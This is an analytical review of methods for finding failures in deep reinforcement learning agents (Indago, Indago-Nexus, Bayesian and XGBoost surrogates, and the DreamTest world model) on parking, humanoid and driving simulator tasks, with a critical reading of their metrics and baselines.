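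Biagiola and Tonella also conclude that saliency helps in almost every case, but their averages support this only for searches that start from recorded failures. With those seeds, saliency raised the count for both algorithms on all three tasks, for example from 22 to 42 for the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar. With random seeds, it raised the count in three cases and lowered it in the other three.

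Biagiola and Tonella checked that the failures were avoidable by resuming training on the configurations each method had found. The agents learned to complete all of them, so none of the failures came from an impossible task.

### Measuring diversity by clustering

Biagiola and Tonella measure input diversity by clustering the failing configurations, and output diversity by clustering the agent's behaviour, which is the car's path or, for Humanoid, the robot's height over time. They use k-means, an algorithm that divides data into k clusters around central points. They pool the failures from all methods before clustering, so that all methods are compared on the same clusters.

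Biagiola and Tonella choose the number of clusters, k, using the silhouette score, which is high when failures are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. They increase k only if this improves the score by at least 20%. They report coverage, the share of clusters a method reaches, and entropy. They divide the entropy by log₂ k, so that 0% means all failures are in one cluster and 100% means they are spread evenly.

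The headline figures of 78% more diverse configurations and 74% more diverse behaviour are increases in average coverage, again for hill climbing with saliency and failure seeds. Over the three tasks, input coverage averaged 86%, compared with 48% for guided sampling, and output coverage averaged 82%, compared with 47%.

A single failure can change coverage a lot. On Parking, guided sampling had an input coverage of 50% and an entropy of 0%, so there must have been two clusters, with all its failures in one of them. One failure in the other cluster would have doubled its coverage. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of failures, so hill climbing's advantage on Humanoid comes partly from finding three failures instead of one.

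The comparison is fairest in Parking, because both methods found 13 failures there. Hill climbing had an input entropy of 93% and an output entropy of 59%, while guided sampling had 0% and 23%. This is good evidence that hill climbing finds more varied failures for the same number of tests.

The genetic algorithm's failures were much more alike than hill climbing's. Its 42 failures on DonkeyCar had an output entropy of 13%, compared with 87% for hill climbing's 11. This is probably because a population tends to converge on whatever the classifier rates most highly, while each hill climb stays near its own starting point.

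The clusters also depend on how Biagiola and Tonella represent behaviour. Episodes differ in length, so the researchers pad the shorter ones with zeros. On Parking, zeros mark the centre of the car park, so the car appears to be there for all the padded steps. Two cars that follow the same path but crash at different times can therefore look quite different.

### When the search follows the classifier's mistakes

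Like any search that maximises a learned score, Indago can end on a harmless configuration that the classifier wrongly scores as likely to cause a failure. A longer search makes this more likely.

Maximising the classifier's score did not make the Parking configurations more dangerous on average than recorded failures. When Biagiola and Tonella replayed Parking failures from the training log, 31 caused the agent to fail again. That is 31% if they replayed 100, as in their other experiments, or 15% if they replayed all 206. Hill climbing started from the same recorded failures, but only 13% of its results caused failures. On DonkeyCar, replay found 13 failures and the genetic algorithm found 42, so the classifier was a much better guide there.

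These mistakes are more likely when failures are scarce. To study this, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks, such as Parking without parked cars. After the first 30% of training, the logs contained only 17 failures on Parking and 13 on DonkeyCar. Humanoid still had 318, but the finished agent hardly ever failed when they were replayed.

They therefore also trained a regressor, which predicts how close an episode comes to failure. It can learn from near misses, such as a car that swings towards the edge of the road and recovers. For Humanoid, it predicts how close the robot's height comes to the permitted limits, and for DonkeyCar, how far the car strays from the centre of the road. For Parking, it predicts the episode's length, which is a poorer signal because a car that starts far from its target also takes longer.

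| Average failures per run | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying failures from training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing with the classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing with the regressor | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The regressor found three to four times as many failures on the two tasks with a good measure of near misses, but no more on Parking. A tester whose agent rarely fails in training should therefore record such a measure from the start, which takes some knowledge of the task.

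### Near-copies of old failures

Another problem is that a search seeded with recorded failures can return one of them unchanged, because the hill climber keeps a configuration if none of its mutated copies scores higher. This could happen often, since the classifier learned from those failures and may already rate them close to 1. Biagiola and Tonella count every confirmed failure, including any already in the log.

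They do compare Indago's failures with replayed ones, using the Gini purity of each cluster:

purity = p² + (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of the cluster's failures that came from Indago. They conclude that the two sets are highly complementary, partly because purity is always above 50%. But with two sets, purity can never be below 50%. If both sets had the same spread over the clusters, hill climbing's 13 Parking failures and the 31 replayed ones would give about 58%, and the measured value for configurations was 60%. For DonkeyCar, the corresponding figures are 50% and 54%. By this measure, hill climbing's failures on these two tasks were hardly different from the recorded ones.

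Such clusters are too coarse to separate a near-copy from a new layout of the same general type. Xu and colleagues later compared each generated configuration directly with the log and counted only novel failures.

### Adding diversity as a second objective

Biagiola and Tonella suggested adding diversity to the fitness function, and Bartlett and colleagues did so in Indago-Nexus. It has two objectives, predicted failure probability and distance from earlier tests, although Xu and colleagues describe it as many-objective. The distance is either the average to all selected tests or the distance to the nearest cluster of them.

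Each search starts from recorded failures and uses saliency-guided mutation, as in Indago. It ends when the Pareto front stops improving. Bartlett and colleagues judge this by the front's hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area that the front dominates. For example, a front with the points (0.9, 2), (0.7, 6) and (0.2, 9) dominates an area of 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, measured from (0, 0). If the area hardly changes over ten generations, Indago-Nexus adds one member of the front to its archive and starts a new search, which has to find something different from everything in the archive.

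| Median of 50 runs | Indago-Nexus | Indago |
|---|---|---|
| Parking: failures | 10 | 14.5 |
| Parking: clusters of behaviour reached | 7 | 5 |
| Parking: input entropy | 64% | 0% |
| Humanoid: failures | 1 | 2 |
| Humanoid: clusters of behaviour reached | 1 | 1 |
| DonkeyCar: clusters of behaviour reached | 5.5 | 3 |

Indago-Nexus reached 40% more clusters on Parking and 83% more on DonkeyCar, but found about a third fewer failures on Parking. That trade makes sense for a developer who wants to know all the ways an agent can fail. However, Bartlett and colleagues compared it only with Indago's genetic algorithm, which finds many failures but little variety, and not with the hill climber that Biagiola and Tonella recommend for diversity. It is therefore unclear how much the second objective adds to the best existing version.

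Their results contain more evidence of classifier errors. On Parking, choosing the member of the front with the highest predicted failure probability led to seven failures, while choosing the best compromise between the objectives led to ten. On DonkeyCar, choosing the highest prediction worked better, as one would expect from a more reliable classifier.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus finds its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than Indago. This is less convincing, because the time to a first failure should vary with luck, yet Indago's median was 150.5 on both Parking and Humanoid and hardly varied between runs. Van den Wildenberg gave Indago's genetic algorithm three seconds per search in *Surrogate Reloaded* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. At that rate, 50 searches take 150 seconds, so the reported time may be how long Indago took to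 generate all its tests.

### Replacing the classifier

Van den Wildenberg's thesis is one of three from Delft that replaced Indago's classifier with another model and kept the genetic algorithm. All three used only the Parking task and counted failures in 50 tests, averaged over 50 runs.

The largest gain came from a Bayesian neural network, which Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, describes as a network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each prediction draws a new set of weights. Training minimises

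−E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)),

where D is the data, w the weights, q(w) their learned distribution and p(w) the distribution assumed beforehand. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises distributions that stray far from the initial assumption. This discourages the network from memorising its few examples of failure.

*XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) used XGBoost, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Van den Wildenberg used an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to learn from the car's movements as well as its starting configuration.

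| Model | Failures in 50 tests | Gain over the standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 14.98 | |
| Bayesian neural network | 19.14 | 27.8% |
| XGBoost | 17.66 | 17.9% |
| LSTM | 17.32 | 15.6% |

Montero González trained 144 versions of the Bayesian network, selected ten by their accuracy on recorded data, and tried each in the genetic algorithm. Only two of the ten found more failures than the standard classifier, and some found barely half as many, so these results do not show that Bayesian networks are generally better. The 27.8% is for the best of the ten. It is a fair measure of that version because it comes from 50 new runs, but choosing the version took 1,500 simulator runs. The standard classifier would have found about 450 failures in that many runs.

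The standard classifier was not tuned further in any of the theses. Ramai warns that this may have favoured XGBoost, and it may also have favoured the other two models.

Accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to success in the search. XGBoost had a precision of 44%, compared with 10% for the standard classifier on the same data, yet it found only 18% more failures. The LSTM, with a precision of 11.5%, found almost as many failures as XGBoost. It was probably about as precise as the standard classifier, which Montero González and Ramai measured at 11% and 10%. Van den Wildenberg considers the LSTM less precise, but compares it with the 24% from Biagiola and Tonella's own test of the standard classifier.

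The best LSTMs were trained on only two time steps per episode, and none of the top 15 used as many as 32. Van den Wildenberg suggests that longer sequences train the model to recognise signs of failure that appear late in an episode, which are absent when it evaluates a starting configuration.

The theses also show that clustering can be an unstable measure of diversity. The standard classifier averages 14.98 failures in all three, which suggests that they share the same baseline runs. However, its output coverage is 43% in Montero González's comparison and 74% in van den Wildenberg's, because each thesis pooled the baseline's failures with those of a different model and so got different clusters. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only within one study.

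According to Xu and colleagues, a later version of Indago-Nexus, from 2026, compared five kinds of failure predictor on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar, and the best predictor depended on the task.

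## A 2026 comparison under one simulator budget

Indago's classifier predicts the probability of failure directly from a starting configuration. DreamTest, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, first predicts the episode step by step and then estimates whether it ends in failure. To evaluate DreamTest, they gave random testing, MDPFuzz, Indago-Nexus and five older failure predictors the same budget of 50 simulator runs. This is the broadest comparison so far of these methods on the same agents.

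### Predicting an episode step by step

DreamTest relies on a world model, a neural network that learns how an environment changes from one step to the next. It learns from the training log, including the states and actions recorded during each episode, which Indago's classifier ignores. To score a configuration, DreamTest generates an "imagined" episode as follows:

1. Turn the configuration into an internal description of the starting situation.
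2. Predict the action the agent would take, such as turning the wheel left.
3. Predict the resulting situation, the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability that it ends in failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the time limit.

Neither the simulator nor the agent runs during this process, because one part of the network has learned to imitate the agent. DreamTest repeats the process K times for each configuration c and computes the score

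s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ wₖₜ fₖₜ,

where wₖₜ is the probability that imagined episode k ends at step t, and fₖₜ is the predicted probability of failure at that step. If an episode that is still running has probability dₜ of ending at step t, then wₜ is dₜ multiplied by the probability of getting that far. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Probability of ending, if still running | Probability that the episode ends here | Predicted failure | Product |
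|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.425. Suppose a second imagined episode has the same failure predictions, but only a 5% chance of ending at step 2. It will most likely continue to step 3 and end safely, so its score is only 0.14. The configuration's score is the average of the two, 0.28. A simpler rule that took the highest failure prediction would give 0.8 for both episodes.

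The score is useful only for ranking. Xu and colleagues trained the network on extra failures, so a score of 0.28 does not mean the agent fails 28% of the time.

DreamTest is, as far as its developers know, the first world model used as a surrogate for testing deep reinforcement learning agents. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* had already learned simpler models, automata that describe how an environment behaves under an agent's control, and proposed them as a basis for testing.

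### Old outcomes and repeated failures

Xu and colleagues also identified two faults in how earlier studies measured success. The first is that labels in the training log become outdated because the agent keeps learning. When they reran configurations with the finished agents, the outcome changed for 2.0% of them on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar.

Even a 2.0% disagreement between the log and the finished agent matters when failures are rare. The log lists about 115 of the 4,547 rerun Parking configurations as failures. The finished agent failed on about 64, only 44 of which were among those 115. If a tester used the log to grade a perfect predictor of the finished agent's failures, the predictor would appear to have 69% precision and 38% recall.

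They therefore graded every predictor twice, once against the log and once against the new outcomes. Against the log, DreamTest's accuracy was 111% higher than that of the best older predictor on Parking, 18% higher on Humanoid and 49% higher on DonkeyCar. Against the new outcomes, these leads were 97%, 12% and 39%. They still trained the predictors on the old labels, and each new label comes from a single run, so chance accounts for some of the changes.

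The second fault is that a search seeded with recorded failures gets credit for returning them unchanged. Xu and colleagues count only novel failures, which are tests that fail in the simulator and whose configurations don't match any recorded failure when every number is rounded to four decimal places.

Counting only novel failures can reverse a result. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of recorded failures, leaving 3.8 novel ones. Ranking random roads with the same predictor produced 12.2 novel failures.

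The rule excludes only exact copies, though. A Parking configuration with heading 0.5001 counts as novel even if the log contains an otherwise identical one with heading 0.5000. A configuration that the agent passed in training and now fails also counts as novel. On DonkeyCar, about 6.4% of the recorded passes failed when rerun, so replaying 50 of them at random would yield about 3.2 "novel" failures, almost as many as the genetic algorithm found.

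### Novel failures in 50 tests

The table gives averages over ten runs. Ranking, a form of guided sampling, scores 3,000 random configurations and runs the top 50. The genetic algorithm and hill climbing come from Indago and are seeded with recorded failures. The standard classifier also comes from Indago. Here, it and DreamTest are each an ensemble of ten separately trained models.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
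|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
| MDPFuzz | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
| MDPFuzz without its novelty rule | 0.7 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
| Indago-Nexus | 5.7 | not run | not run |
| Standard classifier, ranking | 2.7* | 14.3* | 6.4* |
| Standard classifier, genetic algorithm | 11.2 | at most 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Standard classifier, hill climbing | at most 11.2 | 17.6 | 4.6 |
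| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

An asterisk marks a result significantly lower than DreamTest's with the same search. (The marking does not cover the two standard-classifier cells that give only an upper limit.)

DreamTest's best result was 29% higher than the best older predictor's on Parking, 22% higher on Humanoid and 79% higher on DonkeyCar. The Humanoid gain could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the gains on DonkeyCar (p = 0.005) and Parking (p = 0.019) are unlikely to be. The best competing method on DonkeyCar, ranking with a radial basis function (RBF) network, found 6.8 novel failures. An RBF network scores a configuration by its distance from a set of reference points.

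Xu and colleagues list Indago-Nexus among the methods without a surrogate, although it uses Indago's classifier. They ran it only on Parking because the released code supports only that task. The 5.7 failures Indago-Nexus found are best compared with the 5.4 that Indago's genetic algorithm found with a single classifier. Indago led on this task in the study by Bartlett and colleagues, which also counted repeated failures.

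The fuzzer results are weak evidence of how well fuzzing works in longer campaigns. Xu and colleagues used the reimplementation by Mazouni, Gotlieb, Spieker and Acher, which avoids the bugs in the original code, but 50 runs are too few for a fuzzer to learn much about which starts are worth mutating. When Kang and colleagues instead gave each method a fixed amount of time, MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes on BipedalWalker, 49% more than random testing. Unlike the fuzzers and random testing, the predictors use the training log, which gives them thousands of episodes that do not count towards their 50 runs.

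The random baseline for DonkeyCar looks wrong, or at least comes from easier roads. At the failure rates measured in the reruns, 50 random tests should contain an average of 0.7 failures on Parking, 3.3 on Humanoid and 6.4 on DonkeyCar. The first two agree with the table. For DonkeyCar, the ten runs together should contain 64 failures, but random testing found at most seven, or 0.7 per run. If 6.4 is the right baseline, ranking with the standard classifier found no more failures than random testing, and DreamTest found about twice as many. If 0.7 is right, DreamTest found at least 17 times as many.

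### Search against sampling

With the standard classifier, the genetic algorithm found an average of 11.2 novel failures on Parking, about four times as many as ranking, which found 2.7. On DonkeyCar, ranking had the higher average, 6.4 to 5.5, but the difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

In Biagiola and Tonella's count, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures on DonkeyCar and guided sampling found five. Repeated failures may explain much of this lead. Nobody has reported how many of the 42 were copies, but the share could be large, because a genetic algorithm can produce 33 copies in 50 tests. Repeats do not explain the genetic algorithm's lead on Parking, which remains when only novel failures are counted.

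However, ranking used the predictor to score only 3,000 configurations, or 60 for each test it ran, while the genetic algorithm and hill climbing could score up to 5,000 per test, or 250,000 in total. About 42 of 3,000 random Parking configurations would make the agent fail, so even a perfect predictor could not have found a failure for each of ranking's 50 tests. A pool of 250,000 would contain about 3,500 failures. DreamTest's ensemble takes about ten milliseconds per configuration, so it could rank the larger pool in about 42 minutes, and hill climbing already takes 30 to 60 minutes on Parking. Ranking the larger pool would show how much of the lead comes from searching and how much from scoring more configurations.

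On DonkeyCar, ranking with DreamTest found significantly more novel failures than either search, despite scoring far fewer roads. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest accurately identifies the dense group of failures around a recorded road and so keeps the genetic algorithm there, where small mutations reproduce the same crash. A less accurate predictor gives noisier scores, which may let the search move away. The averages fit this explanation. The genetic algorithm found 3.8 novel failures with DreamTest, 5.5 with the standard classifier and 6.7 with Indago's regressor, but neither of the higher averages is significantly different from DreamTest's.

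On Humanoid, DreamTest found about as many failures with all three searches.

### Ten models against one

The ensembles account for much of the improvement over Indago. The next table gives the best average each predictor achieved with any of the three searches.

| Predictor | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard classifier | 5.4 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Ten standard classifiers | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
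| One DreamTest model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Ten DreamTest models | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Ten standard classifiers found more failures than one DreamTest model on Parking and Humanoid. Ten models are less likely to share a mistake that a search could exploit. A tester who already uses Indago can therefore improve it considerably by training the same classifier ten times, which takes less than 100 minutes.

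Among single models, DreamTest's lead on Humanoid is small. Xu and colleagues compare its 12.7 with 10.8 for the strongest rival, but their results also include 11.7 for ranking with a polynomial model.

They also tuned and ran every baseline themselves. Each predictor had the same budget of 60 trials for choosing its settings, but the settings chosen for the standard classifier are identical on all three tasks, including four hidden layers, while DreamTest's vary. Biagiola and Tonella had found one hidden layer best on Humanoid. The classifier may be insensitive to these settings, but an independent team might get better results from it. The comparison also leaves out the XGBoost model that Ramai had found better than the standard classifier on Parking.

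### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar configurations

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precise a predictor remains as the tester lowers the threshold to catch more failures. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the same as the failure rate, which is 0.014 on Parking. The table uses outcomes from the finished agents.

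| Test set | DreamTest | Best older predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid | 0.198 | 0.177 (not significant) |
| DonkeyCar | 0.422 | 0.304 |
| Parking, unseen target spots | 0.067 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Parking, starting positions outside the usual range | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| Humanoid, 20% of starts with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 | 0.231 |
| Humanoid, 5% of starts with the most unusual torso height | 0.327 | 0.303 (not significant) |
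| DonkeyCar, 20% of roads with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 |

DreamTest had the highest average on every set. Its average of 0.120 on Parking is almost nine times what a random ranking would score, but most of the configurations it rates as dangerous are still harmless.

Xu and colleagues call the last five sets out-of-distribution, and their abstract reports gains of up to 145%. The gains were only 16% on the unseen target spots and 8% on the most unusual 5% of Humanoid starts. The out-of-distribution label fits only the two Parking sets. The other three consist of the most extreme members of a random pool, so one random road in five would belong to the DonkeyCar set. These three sets test whether a predictor works on the harder part of the usual range, which matters to a tester but is a less severe challenge than inputs outside that range.

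The unseen target spots are the hardest case. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random pass, so guessing would give 0.5. On these spots, the standard classifier had an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.63 for DreamTest and 0.64 for the RBF network.

Higher accuracy did not always mean finding more failures. On DonkeyCar, the polynomial model had an AUPRC of 0.304, compared with 0.235 for the standard classifier, but ranking with ensembles of polynomial models found 5.4 novel failures, compared with 6.4 for ensembles of standard classifiers.

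### What the imagined episodes contribute

DreamTest learns from more data than the other methods, so its accuracy might come from the extra data alone and not from imagining episodes. To check this, Xu and colleagues removed or changed parts of DreamTest and scored each version against the old labels in the log.

| Version | AUPRC, Parking | AUPRC, Humanoid | AUPRC, DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
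| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Same network, no imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| First half of the episode only | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| First step only | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| Highest failure prediction as the score | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| One imagined episode per configuration | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Standard classifier, for comparison | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.213 |

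For the second row, the researchers measured how much imagining an episode helps. They kept the trained network but replaced the imagined episode with a linear classifier fitted to the network's description of the starting situation. On DonkeyCar, this did worse than the standard classifier, so DreamTest's whole advantage there comes from the imagined drive. On Humanoid, the linear classifier did almost as well as the full method. The configuration already specifies the robot's pose and velocities, which probably determine whether it will fall. On Parking, the linear classifier kept more than half of the full method's gain over the standard classifier.

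Xu and colleagues conclude that predictions improve as the model imagines more of the episode, but the results for shortened episodes are harder to interpret. The score gives weight only to steps where an episode may end, and 93% of Humanoid episodes last until the time limit. Cutting these episodes in half therefore removes the steps that carry most of the weight, which could explain why imagining half an episode scores much worse than imagining none.

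The imagined episodes are only rough copies of real ones. After 30 steps, their typical error was 32% lower on Parking than the error from always predicting the average recorded trajectory, but only 9% lower on Humanoid and 8% lower on DonkeyCar. The imitation of the agent was also weakest on DonkeyCar, where it accounted for 64% of the variation in the agent's actions, compared with 82% on Parking. The imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashes. This pushes the scores towards zero, but DreamTest needs only the order of the roads, which can still be right.

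### How varied the failures are

Xu and colleagues clustered the agent's behaviour in the novel failures, as Biagiola and Tonella had done, to check whether the failures were just small variations on one crash. Because the result can depend on the number of clusters, they repeated the comparison for every number from 2 to 40.

With ranking, DreamTest's failures covered the most clusters at almost every setting on Parking and Humanoid. On DonkeyCar, failures found with several older predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest's when the clusters were few and broad, but DreamTest led when they were many and narrow. With hill climbing, DreamTest had a large lead on Parking but not on the other two tasks.

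The genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar was again the exception. On average, its 3.8 novel failures fell into 1.1 clusters, while the 12.2 found by ranking fell into 4.8. Most of the genetic algorithm's "new" failures were therefore the same crash on slightly different roads.

Like Indago's coverage measure, this one favours methods that find more failures. It also pads short episodes with zeros, so on DonkeyCar a crashed car appears to return to the centre of the road and stay there.

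### Training time and the cost of a failure

One DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train on Parking or Humanoid and an hour on DonkeyCar, so an ensemble takes more than three hours on Parking or Humanoid and about ten on DonkeyCar. After training, a run of 50 tests takes 2 to 30 minutes with ranking and 25 minutes to two hours with the genetic algorithm. Hill climbing takes up to an hour on Parking and Humanoid, but 30 to 40 hours on DonkeyCar. Many recorded DonkeyCar failures are roads that barely satisfy the validity rules, so the search keeps generating invalid neighbours. The standard classifier has the same problem.

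On a fast simulator, whether DreamTest is worth using depends on these computing times. On Parking, training ten models and running one hill-climbing campaign takes about four hours and finds 14.5 novel failures, or one every 16 to 18 minutes. Random testing needs about 100 runs per failure, which takes 17 minutes at ten seconds per run, so the two methods are about equally fast. If each run took a minute, random testing would need 100 minutes per failure and DreamTest about 20. Later campaigns on the same agent take much less time because they reuse the models.

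*SimFusion* (2026) tests driving software by combining a simulator that takes little compute with a more accurate one. It averaged 44 seconds per confirmed failure, excluding the time spent preparing its predictor, or 62 seconds with that one-time preparation spread over six campaigns. Ordinary surrogate-assisted testing averaged 99 seconds, including training.

DreamTest found its first failure after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 simulator runs, depending on the task and search. The older predictors took 1 to 48 runs, and some combinations of predictor, task and search found no failure in 50 runs.

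### Logs with few failures

A world model can predict only the kinds of failure it learned from its training data. In an extreme example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained world models on 10,000 recorded steps in which a four-legged robot never fell, then trained walking policies inside those models. In the single-network models, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In an ordinary physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

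DreamTest has better data, because its logs contain failures and it runs every selected test in the real simulator. A mistaken prediction can waste a run or steer testing away from a real danger, but it cannot produce a false report of a failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduce the failures of robot policies, and warns that such gaps can make a policy appear ready for use when small changes to the scene would make it fail.

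The logs in this comparison contained quite a few failures, with 132 on Parking, 836 on Humanoid and 663 on DonkeyCar. Biagiola and Tonella's easier versions of Parking and DonkeyCar produced only 17 and 13 failures after the early part of training. Nobody has yet reported how DreamTest performs with so few failures in the log.
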